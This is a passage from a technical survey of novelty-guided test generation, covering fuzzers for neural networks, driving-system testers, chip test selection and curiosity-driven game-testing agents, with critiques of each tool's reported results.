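| RIGAA | 4.2 | 0.059 | 71 |
| RoadSign | 2.4 | 0.034 | 71 |
| EvoMBT | 1.4 | 0.020 | 70 |

The last column is almost constant, so nearly every failure must have fallen in its own cell. CRAG, which builds roads from systematic combinations of lengths and curves, won because it caused the most failures. The competition had no random baseline, but under a measure like this, any search that finds more failures than random search will usually look more diverse too.

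"Random search" also means different things in different studies. Humeniuk and colleagues compared random search with their own tool, AmbieGen, which uses NSGA-II with scores for danger and novelty. To save time, AmbieGen calculates each candidate road's danger with a simplified model of the car and sends only the best roads to the full simulator.

Its novelty score is the Jaccard distance between a test and its parent:

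$$1 - \frac{|T \cap T_{\text{parent}}|}{|T \cup T_{\text{parent}}|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of parts that make up the test, such as the segments of a road. If parent and child each have five segments and share three, they have seven distinct segments between them, and the distance is $1 - 3/7$, or about 0.57. This measure rewards big changes from one generation to the next, but not distance from everything tried before, so a road that changes back into its grandparent can score as well as an entirely new one.

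In two hours, AmbieGen found an average of nine failures in a robot that had to cross a room full of obstacles, compared with two for random search. For a lane-keeping car, it found 14 failures, compared with eight for random search. The lane-keeping results show no significant difference in failure diversity between the two methods (p = 0.912), despite the advantage claimed in the abstract.

The random search in the lane-keeping experiment generated about 5,090 roads for each one it sent to the simulator, trying them all on the simplified model and picking the most dangerous. AmbieGen sent about seven roads after a similar number of trials. As a result, AmbieGen tested 138 valid roads in the simulator and random search tested 65. About 10% of AmbieGen's roads caused a failure, compared with about 12% of those from random search, so AmbieGen found more failures only because it tested more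 roads.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati cite later work on lane keeping by Humeniuk and co-workers, in which random search produced more diverse tests than NSGA-II. This finding agrees with Sorokin, Safin and Nejati's own result and conflicts with that of Ebadi and colleagues.

The failure rate also affects the comparison, but only under some measures. When failures are rare, random search finds few of them, which worsens its CID and reduces the number of map cells it reaches. Comparing equal-sized samples of failures removes that handicap. In the language-model study, random search found only 16 failures per run in the open-source car controls with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 56 for goal-guided search. It still covered 45% of clusters, against 36% for goal-guided search, because the comparison ignored most of the failures goal-guided search had found.

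## Using learned models to judge which tests are new

The designer of a behaviour descriptor has to guess which differences between runs will matter, and a bad guess can leave a fault undetected. Each new system also needs its own descriptor, because a measure such as lane drift doesn't apply to a radar chip. Several tools therefore use a learned model. The tester records a great deal about each run, and the model finds patterns in the records and measures how far a new test departs from them.

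A learned model can describe a finished run, which helps the search choose better tests to mutate but doesn't save the time that run took. A model can also predict whether a test will be new before it runs, so that the tester can skip the familiar ones. Each test correctly skipped saves a whole simulation, but the model has to make its prediction from the test's settings alone.

### TensorFuzz and distance between activations

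Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, carried AFL's loop over to neural networks. They replaced the coverage map with the network's *activations*, the numbers its neurons output on the way to an answer. The loop has five steps:

1. Choose an input from the corpus, favouring recent additions. An input added one unit of time after another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.
2. Mutate it. For an image, add random noise to the pixels. For text, delete, insert or replace one character.
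3. Run a batch of mutants through the network and record their activations.
4. Find the stored activations nearest to each mutant's. If the distance exceeds a fixed threshold, add the mutant to the corpus.
5. Save any mutant that the oracle counts as a failure.

Suppose a network chooses between two answers and its last layer gives each one a score. A stored image scored (2.0, 0.5). A mutant that scores (2.1, 0.4) is 0.14 away from the stored image, and one that scores (1.2, 0.9) is 0.89 away. With a threshold of 0.5, TensorFuzz keeps only the second mutant. The network still gives the same answer for it, but by a smaller margin, so a further mutation may change the answer.

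This rule is the same as Ankou's, except that it uses activations instead of branch counts. The tester chooses which activations to record. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from the last layer or the one before it.

The first TensorFuzz experiment was a search for inputs that make a network output "not a number", the value a computer produces when a calculation has no valid result. One of the calculations in a digit-reading network was deliberately written in an unsafe way. None of the images in the dataset triggered the error, but in each of ten runs TensorFuzz found an image that did. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

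They then rounded another digit network from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a common way to reduce the computing resources a network needs. Both versions gave the same answers on all 10,000 test images. With a limit on how far each pixel could change, TensorFuzz found a disagreement for 70% of its starting images, while random search found none with the same number of mutations. In a third experiment, on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words in 24 hours, and random search got it to produce one.

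These large differences may not be due entirely to the novelty rule. TensorFuzz can mutate its own mutants, so small changes add up. Odena and Goodfellow don't say whether their random search could do the same. If it only altered the starting images once, a fuzzer that kept mutants at random might have matched part of TensorFuzz's improvement. The language-model result also comes from a single run of each method.

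### Neuron coverage as a guide to faults

Before TensorFuzz, researchers had tried a closer analogy with code coverage. *Neuron coverage*, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates strongly:

$$\text{NC}(T,t) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : \max_{x \in T} \text{out}(n,x) > t\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tests, $N$ is the set of neurons, $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on test $x$, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. If a network has six neurons, of which four have outputs above 0 and one has an output above 0.75, its coverage is 67% with $t = 0$ and 17% with $t = 0.75$.

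The argument for neuron coverage was that it distinguishes between sets of tests when code coverage doesn't. *DeepXplore* reports that the 10,000 images of a standard digit test set covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons, depending on the network. Others found the measure far too easy to satisfy. Odena and Goodfellow cite work in which 25 random images of digits covered nearly all of a network's neurons.

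The choice of threshold can produce differences this large. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a set of test images covered 96% of the neurons in one small digit-recognition network with a threshold of 0 and 4% with a threshold of 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage helps find faults. They used two adversarial attacks, which are algorithms that make small changes to an image until a network misclassifies it. They added a reward to each attack for spreading activity evenly over the neurons in a layer, which raises coverage. By varying the weight of this reward, they made 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that the network misclassified.

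Only two of the 64 combinations showed a strong positive correlation, both for the same network and attack. The correlation was negative in 33. As the weight of the coverage reward rose from zero to its maximum, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images and, in about a third of the combinations, with predictions that favoured a few answers.

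Some of this decline is unsurprising, because an attack given a second goal usually does worse at its first. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using coverage as a target than against using it to describe a set of tests. The relationship also wasn't always negative. For ResNet56, an image-recognition network, five of the eight correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6. Testers can't rely on coverage for guidance unless they already know how it relates to faults in the network they are testing. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the objective, though they don't call it useless.

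*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why the earlier results were more favourable. The tools that raised coverage also searched for adversarial inputs, and that search, rather than the increase in coverage, probably found the faults.

Researchers still compare testing neural networks to testing code. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that covering more of a program's statements makes a tester more likely to find a bug, so tests of a network should likewise cover its patterns of neuron activity.

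Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They examine Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure that needs no threshold because it uses the variance of each neuron's outputs and how the outputs of different neurons vary together. Their first objection is that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

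The original solution to this problem was to ignore any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, all four count and the score is 62.5, but if they come last, the score is 100. In experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%.

Kim and colleagues also reject the assumption that a test set that finds more faults should have higher coverage. A set of only unusual cases may find many faults but leave most ordinary behaviour untested. This objection applies to any coverage measure, including AFL's.

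TensorFuzz avoids some of these problems because it compares whole patterns of activation instead of counting neurons one at a time. But it also relies on faults producing unusual activations, and its own experiments tested this on only a few small networks.

### BehAVExplor and groups of driving behaviour

Activations describe a network's response to one input, whereas a drive lasts many seconds and includes thousands of responses. BehAVExplor, a test generator by Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), describes the whole drive by what the car did:

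1. Record the car's motion, including its speed and heading, and fill any gaps so that there is a reading every 0.1 seconds.
2. For each reading, take one second of driving and summarise each quantity by eight statistics, such as its average, maximum and variance.
3. Sort the summaries into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar items together without needing labels.
4. Replace each summary with the name of its group, which turns the drive into a sequence of letters.

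To compute the distance between two drives, BehAVExplor counts the positions at which their letters differ, adds the difference in length, and divides the total by the length of the longer sequence. For example, AABBC and AABCCDD differ at one of their five shared positions, and the second is two letters longer, so the distance is 3/7, or 0.43. BehAVExplor treats a drive as new if its distance from every stored drive is more than 0.4.

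The search adds a passing test to the corpus if the test's drive is new or comes closer to a violation than its parent's did. A violation means hitting another vehicle, touching a forbidden line or failing to reach the destination. A second score, which Cheng and colleagues call energy, sets each test's chance of becoming a parent. It rises when the test's mutants fail or come closer to failing, and it falls slightly each time the search picks the test. If a test has little energy, the search gives other vehicles new routes instead of adjusting their existing ones.

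Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, on four tasks: crossing a junction, turning left, following a lane and changing lanes. They supplied Apollo with the true positions of nearby objects, so the experiment didn't test how well it detects them. Each method ran for 12 hours per task, with five repetitions.

The BehAVExplor paper compares its method with three other generators. AVFuzzer uses a genetic algorithm to find risky scenarios and then searches around them. SAMOTA uses fast approximations of the simulator to choose its tests. The random version mutates tests picked at random from the corpus, without feedback. The paper also evaluates BehAVExplor without its novelty rule and, separately, without its energy score. The table shows the total for the three types of violation, averaged over the four tasks.

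| Method | Violations in 12 hours | Kinds of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.6 | 5.1 |
| AVFuzzer | 39.2 | 5.4 |
| SAMOTA | 23.3 | 3.5 |
| BehAVExplor | 60.9 | 7.2 |
| BehAVExplor without novelty | 70.4 | 4.5 |
| BehAVExplor without energy | 52.0 | 6.8 |

BehAVExplor found 55% more violations than AVFuzzer, the best of the other generators. Cheng and colleagues report 62%, but their total for lane changing is ten higher than the sum of the counts that make it up. BehAVExplor found 7.2 kinds of violation on average, 1.8 more than AVFuzzer, but the paper gives 7.2 as its lead over the best alternative.

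On all four tasks, removing BehAVExplor's novelty rule increased the number of violations but reduced the number of kinds of violation to below what the random version found. As with the parking system, a search that rewards only failure finds many examples of a few kinds of failure. Here, though, the search with a novelty reward found more violations and more kinds than the random one.

BehAVExplor's developers sorted the violations into kinds by hand. This makes the categories more meaningful than automatic clusters but leaves room for bias. Across all runs, BehAVExplor found all 16 kinds on their list, AVFuzzer found 12, the random version 10 and SAMOTA 8. In one kind, Apollo treated a slow vehicle as parked and drove into it. In another, Apollo overtook on the wrong side of the road although the next lane in its own direction was empty.

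Cheng and colleagues define their violation score so that lower values are closer to a violation. They also report a correlation of −0.22 to −0.28 between a drive's novelty and its violation score, which they take as a sign that the two goals conflict. If the score is defined the same way here, the correlation means that newer drives came slightly closer to violations. The experiment without the novelty rule is better evidence of a conflict.

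On the junction task, BehAVExplor found ten kinds of violation when its descriptor covered a full second of driving, but only five when it grouped single readings, which can't show whether a car is speeding up or weaving. The model took little time to run. BehAVExplor spent 10.8 of its 12 hours driving in the simulator, compared with 11.3 for the random version.

### MDPFuzz and unlikely sequences

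*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) tests agents' policies from different starting situations. Each run produces a sequence of states, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft at each moment. The fuzzer estimates how likely that sequence is, given the earlier runs, and treats unlikely sequences as new, so it doesn't have to compare each run with stored ones.

It would need an enormous number of runs to estimate the likelihood of whole sequences directly. MDPFuzz therefore assumes that each state depends only on the one before it, which allows it to build up the estimate one step at a time:

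$$p(s_0,\ldots,s_M) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-1}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and each fraction measures how likely the next state is given the present one. MDPFuzz estimates $p$ with two Gaussian mixture models, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. A Gaussian mixture model adds up several bell-shaped curves to approximate how dense the data are in each region.

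MDPFuzz picks starting situations where a small change made a large difference to the agent's reward, and mutates them. It keeps a mutant that doesn't crash the agent if the mutant's reward is lower than its parent's or the mutant's density is below 0.01. It then updates the models. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a sequence has a density of 0.008, so the fuzzer keeps it. The update raises that sequence's density to 0.048, and similar sequences no longer count as new.

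The time the learned model takes to judge a test doesn't grow with the corpus. The model judged one driving sequence in 0.25 seconds, whereas comparing the sequence with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds. The 54 seconds seems unusually slow. Each sequence had 100 states of 17 numbers, so computing the straight-line distance to all 1,000 would need 1.7 million subtractions, which a modern processor can do in milliseconds.

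Pang and colleagues tested MDPFuzz on five systems: two that drive cars, one that avoids collisions between aircraft, one that walks on two legs, and a group of agents that must move without bumping into one another. In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found an average of between 81 and 162 crashes, depending on the system. It found more crashes with the density rule than without it on every system. On the aircraft system, the version without the rule almost stopped finding crashes after four hours, while the full version found 37 more in the next eight. The study didn't compare MDPFuzz with random search.

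After further training on these crashes, the aircraft system crashed 29 times in a new 12-hour test, down from 139, and did as well as before in ordinary situations.

### What the replication confirmed

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. In the test of the moving group, the corpus stored the situation at the end of each run instead of at the start, so new tests began where old ones had finished. In the walking test, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. The code also capped each fraction in the density formula at 1, which the published method doesn't do.

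The version without the density rule existed for only one system, and it still calculated densities that it never used. This took time away from running tests. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original comparison had the same flaw, which would have put the simpler fuzzer at a disadvantage.

They first repaired the code and repeated the experiment on four of the systems. The fuzzer without the density rule found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of them, and MDPFuzz found more on the fourth, the driving agent.

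They then reimplemented MDPFuzz from its published description, added three systems and gave every method 5,000 tests, so time spent calculating densities no longer reduced the number of tests MDPFuzz could run. The simpler fuzzer still found at least as many failures on all seven systems, including 175% more on the aircraft system and 33% more on the driving agent. Calculating densities also more than doubled the running time on every system except the driving agent, whose simulator was so slow that the calculations added relatively little.

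The claim that MDPFuzz finds failures therefore held, and choosing tests by reward and sensitivity proved useful. Both fuzzers beat random search on six of the seven systems. Contrary to the original claim, however, the density rule did not increase the number of failures found. Mazouni and colleagues tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the models' other settings, and none made the rule worthwhile.

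On the seventh system, a lunar lander, the fuzzers did no better than random search. Only about 0.5% of starting situations led to failure, and these were concentrated in certain regions, so rare failures alone don't guarantee that directed search will beat random search.

The density rule probably failed because the sequences are long. Mazouni and colleagues noticed that most densities were close to either zero or infinity. If each step of an ordinary 100-state run has a density of 0.9, the product over the 99 steps is about 0.00003, far below the threshold, so the run counts as new. If each step has a density of 1.1, which is possible because densities can exceed 1, the product is about 12,500 and the run counts as familiar. A slight difference per step therefore determines whether a run counts as new, and changing the threshold from 0.01 to 1 hardly matters. Using an average per step would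 avoid this.

The replication counted failures, but BehAVExplor's results show that a novelty rule can find fewer failures while adding new kinds. Mazouni and colleagues also checked variety by plotting the failures on a two-dimensional map. On four systems, all three methods' failures were spread in much the same way. On the driving agent and the moving group, random search's failures were spread widely, while both fuzzers' failures formed clusters. The maps show no sign that the density rule added variety, but they are weak evidence because they compress as many as 406 input settings into two dimensions. One later variant, CureFuzz, replaces the density model with a curiosity score.

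### Choosing chip tests before simulation

A novelty model can save more time if it judges tests before they are run, which matters to hardware engineers because their simulations can be slow. Before manufacturing a chip, they simulate its design on many random tests and record which events on a long list have occurred inside it. Zheng, Eder and Blackmore (2022), in *Using Neural Networks for Novelty-based Test Selection to Accelerate Functional Coverage Closure*, studied a chip design that processes radar signals in cars. Each test took an average of two hours to simulate. The original project simulated nearly two million tests over six months, on almost 1,000 machines.

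Their method starts with 100 random tests and trains a neural network on them. The network then scores every test not yet simulated, and the engineers simulate the 1,000 most novel. They retrain the network on all the tests simulated so far and repeat. Each test consists of the settings of the chip's 290 configuration registers and the radar data to process. The network receives only the settings, condensed to 265 numbers.

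Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to score a test. The simplest, which Blackmore and colleagues introduced in 2021 on the same chip, uses an *autoencoder*. This network squeezes the 265 numbers into 64 and then tries to reconstruct the originals. It learns to do this well for tests like those it has seen, so a large error suggests that a test is unusual:

$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(I_j - O_j)^2$$

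Here $I_j$ is the $j$-th number in the test, $O_j$ is its reconstruction and $n$ is how many numbers the test has. If a test with three settings is (1, 0, 1) and the network returns (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), the score is 0.02. If the network returns (0.7, 0.3, 0.9) for another test, (0, 1, 1), that test scores 0.33, so it goes first.

The second method trains a network to predict which of 50 events a test will trigger. It then scores a test's novelty using the neurons inside the network rather than the predictions, adding up how far each neuron's output is from its 15 nearest values on earlier tests.

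The third method scores each simulated test by the events it triggered, with rarer events adding more, and trains a network to predict this score from the test's settings. An event that $h$ tests have triggered adds $1/(h\sqrt{h})$ to the score. An event triggered by four tests therefore adds 0.125, as much as 125 events each triggered by 100 tests.

The experiment used 85,411 tests whose results were already available. The table shows how many fewer simulations each method needed than random selection. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the baseline strong by running random selection 5,000 times and using the 50th-best result.

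| Scoring method | Average saving to reach 99% of events | Average saving to reach 99.5% | Range at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 44.3% | 41.2% | 37.3–44.8% |
| Neuron outputs | 22.3% | 14.4% | 5.8–20.7% |
| Predicted rarity of events | 47.6% | 38.0% | 24.5–49.4% |

All three methods beat the baseline in each of their ten runs. The networks needed 19 to 33 hours of computing in total, about as much as 10 to 17 simulations, which hardly reduced the saving. The autoencoder did about as well as the method that learned which events a test triggered, so on this chip unusual settings were a good guide to unusual behaviour.

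The pool of tests may have made the task easier than it would be in a new project. It included 3,076 tests from the finished project that together triggered every event. Engineers had spent months writing constraints to reach the events that ordinary random tests missed. Tests made under those constraints could stand out from the 82,335 random ones, which would let a novelty score find them quickly. These tests would not exist at the start of a project. The study also measures events, not bugs. Engineers still write tests by hand for the last few events.

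A model can also be applied partway through a run. Mazouni and colleagues describe a variant of MDPFuzz that checks the sequence at set points and stops the run if it isn't varied enough so far. Stopping a run early saves only part of it, but the model's prediction can then draw on behaviour already observed in that run.

### Mistaking noise for novelty

A learned measure can give high scores to differences that don't matter. Odena and Goodfellow rejected the simplest rule, which counts an input as new if it produces any set of activations not seen before, because nearly every input would pass. TensorFuzz uses a distance threshold instead, but it may still store the same input twice because some networks give slightly different results each time they run.

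Kim and colleagues describe a harder case. To test Neural Coverage, its inventors made two sets of images by adding faint random noise to 100 originals, with about 100 copies of each in one set and 1,000 in the other. The inventors assumed that both sets were less diverse than 10,000 different photographs. A person would agree, but the network may respond to the copies in many different ways. Their value as tests depends on whether the noise could occur in use.

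For a car, a delay can have the same effect. Suppose a 30-second drive changes from one of BehAVExplor's groups to another 12 times. If the car sets off one second later but otherwise drives the same way, each change comes ten readings later. Up to 120 letters no longer match and the sequence is ten letters longer, so the distance can reach 130/310, or 0.42, at which BehAVExplor would count the drive as new. A distance that allowed for delays would avoid this, but Cheng and colleagues rejected one because it would also treat crawling behind a slow vehicle as the same as driving normally.

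Randomness in the simulator adds to the problem, as it does for feature maps. In CARLA, which the MDPFuzz experiments used for driving agents, other vehicles take a random direction at junctions, so a discovery that the fuzzer attributes to a test may be due to chance.

### Missing what the model has never seen

The opposite error is more dangerous, because the search then discards the behaviour it was meant to find. K-means assigns every second of driving to one of ten groups, even if that second fits none of them well. If no earlier drive included a skid, K-means puts the first one in the nearest group, perhaps the one for sharp turns. BehAVExplor recalculates its groups only after accepting a drive as new, so a drive whose only unusual feature is the skid may never trigger the update.

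MDPFuzz's formula can also fail for states far from the data its models were fitted to. Both $p(s_t,s_{t+1})$ and $p(s_t)$ are tiny there, so their ratio can take almost any value. If the first is $10^{-9}$ and the second $10^{-12}$, the step contributes a factor of 1,000 and makes a very strange sequence look common.

Zheng and colleagues point out that one odd test in the training data can also prevent later odd tests from being recognized as new. Some methods record the range of each neuron's output and count anything outside it as new. If the outputs so far lie between 0 and 1, a single outlier at 10 stretches the range, and a later output of 5 no longer counts as new, although nothing like it has occurred. Measuring the distance to the nearest earlier values solves this, because 5 is far from both 1 and 10.

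No scoring method can make up for information the model doesn't receive. The chip models received only the register settings, so two tests with the same settings but completely different radar data would get the same score.

Testers can check whether the model mistakes noise for novelty by running the same test several times. If the distance between repeats is often above the threshold, the search is storing noise. To check for missed novelty, they can leave one known kind of behaviour out of the training data and see whether the model scores it as new. A model that passes may still miss kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to leave out.

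## Test agents that seek unfamiliar states

Most of the searches described so far choose a test before it runs. MDPFuzz, for example, picks the starting situation and leaves the rest to the simulator and the system under test. Another approach puts a testing agent inside the simulator, where it chooses an action at every step. The agent might play a video game to test the game itself, or control a pedestrian who walks in front of a simulated car. It earns a reward for reaching states it has rarely seen.

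Seeking unfamiliar states helps when a failure appears only after a long series of the right actions. For example, a player may have to jump across five rocks to reach a hole in a game's map. An agent that can build on each successful jump has the same advantage over random play that AFL gets from keeping partly valid files.

### Curiosity rewards

The simplest *curiosity reward* depends on how often the agent has visited a state. Positions in a 3D game vary continuously, so an agent almost never returns to exactly the same one. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore store a position only if it is more than 5 metres from every stored one. Otherwise, they count it as another visit to the nearest stored position. The reward is

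$$R = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{N}{500}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of visits to that stored position, including the current one. The reward falls to zero after 500 visits.

Suppose the agent is in a corridor with two stored positions, one at 0 metres with 400 visits and one at 6 metres with 99. The table shows three moves it could make next.

| Agent moves to | Counts as | Visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
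| 1 m | Another visit to 0 m | 401 | 0.099 |
| 8 m | Another visit to 6 m | 100 | 0.400 |
| 12 m | A new position | 1 | 0.499 |

Other versions use $1/N$ or $1/\sqrt{N}$, which fall much faster. After 100 visits, $1/N$ gives 1% of the first-visit reward and $1/\sqrt{N}$ gives 10%, while Gordillo and colleagues' formula still gives about 80%.

Like Lehman and Stanley's novelty score, this reward falls as a region becomes crowded. But it scores each moment of a run rather than the whole run, so the agent can learn which actions lead to rare states. An agent that learns to jump between rocks in one place can use the same skill elsewhere.

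Counting works less well if the agent sees the game as images, because hardly any two images are identical. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure unfamiliarity with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$. The second trains on the images the agent has seen and tries to predict those numbers. The reward is its squared error:

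$$r(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the fixed network outputs (0.3, −0.8) for an image and the second network predicts (0.1, −0.5). The reward is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. After training on many similar images, the second network might predict (0.29, −0.78), and the reward would drop to 0.0005. The fixed network only needs to output the same numbers whenever the same image appears, so the numbers don't have to mean anything.

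Some earlier methods rewarded an agent when it failed to predict what happened next. Such an agent may stop in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture. Burda and colleagues avoid this problem by training the second network to predict an output that is fixed for each image. But static could still earn some reward for a while, because each picture is new.

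In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level, agents that received only the curiosity reward consistently found more than half of the rooms. They explored more when losing a game didn't cut off the curiosity rewards they could expect later, probably because this gave them less reason to avoid risky moves.

### Curious players in a large map

Gordillo and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts built a map 500 metres square, with climbable walls, lifts and places that a player can reach only by a series of jumps, and planted faults in it. They trained 320 agents at once, which shared a policy and a list of positions. Each agent played for a minute and then restarted from a stored position. A position visited once was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one visited 100 times.

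The curious agents covered about 90% of the map in 24 hours. Random players reached only the easily accessible areas, even though they restarted from stored positions in the same way. The difference must come from what the curious agents learned about moving around, such as how to make several jumps in a row.

To find faults, the researchers drew a boundary around the playable area and recorded paths that crossed it, which revealed a planted gap in a wall. They also looked for places where an unusually large number of runs ended, which suggested that agents were getting stuck. This revealed all the planted traps. The agents also exposed faults that nobody had planted, including one where the game's physics engine threw a trapped player into the sky and another where players could climb past a wall that should have required a lift.

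Gordillo and colleagues don't say how many of these faults the random players found. The reward also depends only on position, so an agent gains nothing by returning to a familiar place carrying a different object, and it might miss faults that depend on the object.

In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game than a single agent, and did so faster.

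Seeking rare positions is a poor way to find faults in some games. A hockey player can easily reach most of the ice, and the fault may be a move that scores almost every time. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study on the hockey game NHL26, therefore uses a form of diversified search, which looks for varied behaviour among agents that still score a high percentage of their shots.

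### Go-Explore

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) identifies two problems with curiosity rewards. An agent can lose track of a promising area before it has finished exploring there. Agents also usually explore by mixing random actions into everything they do, which can stop them from getting back to the edge of the explored region. If that edge is 100 steps away and any random action on the way ruins the attempt, an agent that acts randomly 5% of the time will reach it in 0.6% of its attempts.

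Their algorithm, *Go-Explore*, separates returning from exploring. Lehman and Stanley are among its five authors. It works as follows:

1. Choose a state from the archive, favouring promising ones, such as those with few visits.
2. Return to it, usually by loading a saved copy of the simulator's state.
3. Explore from there, for example by taking random actions.
4. Group similar states into cells. If a state belongs to a new cell, store it together with the actions that led to it.
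5. If the cell is already in the archive, replace its entry when the new route is shorter or has a better score. Return to step 1.

Go-Explore's archive resembles a MAP-Elites feature map, but Go-Explore extends an earlier run instead of changing that run's settings and starting again. If a player takes 50 seconds to reach the third rock, restoring a state saved there skips those 50 seconds on every later attempt to reach the fourth.

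*Go-Explore* (2019) describes the first version, which averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge without special knowledge of the game, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods. Ecoffet and colleagues also tried the algorithm on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. An agent with a visit-count reward and the same cells had 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore, but it reached only a fraction of the cells and never learned to grasp the object reliably.

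Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, compared Go-Explore with random-network curiosity and random play on three game maps. Go-Explore covered the largest, a city 1.5 kilometres square, in ten hours on one machine, while the other two methods made little progress. On a small map, Go-Explore consistently found both planted faults: a wall that players could climb and fall off, and a solid block that they could enter.

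Go-Explore used random actions in step 3. When Lu and colleagues replaced these with a curiosity-driven agent, the search was faster at first, but random actions covered more by the end. This seems to contradict the results of Gordillo and colleagues, whose random players did badly despite restarting from stored positions.

The likely explanation is how often the players restarted. Lu and colleagues restarted them every 128 steps and Gordillo and colleagues every 3,000, so Lu's players made about 23 attempts for each one by Gordillo's. A random player on the third rock will probably fall off within a few seconds, after which the rest of a long run is of little use. However, the two maps also required different movements, and nobody has tested both restart intervals on the same map.

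Lu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which stored state to start from. Games often have a *navigation mesh*, a map of where the designers expect characters to walk. Starting near unvisited parts of the mesh covered the mesh fastest, but on the city map it reached far fewer positions overall than starting from rarely visited places. The extra positions matter because a player who gets far from the mesh has often found a fault.

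### Stress testing a car without a hint

*Adaptive stress testing* uses an agent to look for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each step, the agent sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. With the signs simplified, its reward is

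$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits the pedestrian} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if the run ends without a collision} \\ -M(a) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $M(a)$ measures how unusual the action $a$ is, $d$ is the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, and $\alpha$ is a large penalty for finding no failure. The term $\beta d$ gives the agent a hint of how close it came to a failure.

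Without the hint, $\beta$ is zero, so a miss by ten centimetres has the same final penalty as a miss by ten metres. The remaining signal can even be deceptive, because it rewards ordinary pedestrian behaviour, and a well-designed car rarely hits a pedestrian who behaves normally.

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with two methods they had used before. One was deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the actions. The other was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of action sequences and extends branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried.

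| Scenario | Hint | Steps | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | Found the likeliest failures | Found failures | Found the least likely failures |
| Medium | No | 50 | Found none | Found the likeliest failures | Found less likely failures |
| Hard | No | 100 | Found none | Found none | Found failures |

The hard scenario is the same five-second crossing as the medium one, but divided into twice as many steps, each half as long. Go-Explore therefore had an advantage only when there was no hint and the agent had to make a long series of decisions, and it was the worst of the three when it had a useful hint.

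A second phase of training improved the results of every method that had found a failure. It started near the end of a failing run and worked backwards to try to find a more likely way to cause the collision.

Koren and Kochenderfer wanted this version of Go-Explore to work with simulators whose internal state they couldn't read, so they defined each cell by the step number and the approximate action. As a result, the search doesn't recognise unfamiliar states. Two runs with similar actions at step 30 share a cell even if the pedestrian is in a different place. To return to a cell, the search replays the actions that led there. It also prefers cells with a high estimated reward, so novelty only partly guides it.

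The experiment covers one crossing, and the paper reports no repeated runs or comparison with random search. It measures how likely the failures are, but not how many kinds there are.

### Evolving players for Scratch games

In *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty*, Patric Feldmeier and Gordon Fraser tested games written in Scratch, a programming language for children. Their tool, Neatest, evolves neural networks that play a game to reach a chosen statement in its code. A statement counts as covered only if the network can reach it in ten randomised runs.

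Neatest normally selects networks by how close they come to executing the statement. In CreateYourWorld, the score rewards getting close to a portal on the far side of a wall, so it penalises networks that turn back to go round the wall. In PokéClicker, the code checks the names of menus, which give no measure of closeness, so most networks get the same score. The new version breaks such ties by novelty, which it measures by comparing the final state of each game with its 15 nearest neighbours.

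Feldmeier and Fraser ran both versions ten times on each game, for ten hours at a time.

| Game | Statement coverage without novelty | Statement coverage with novelty |
|---|---|---|
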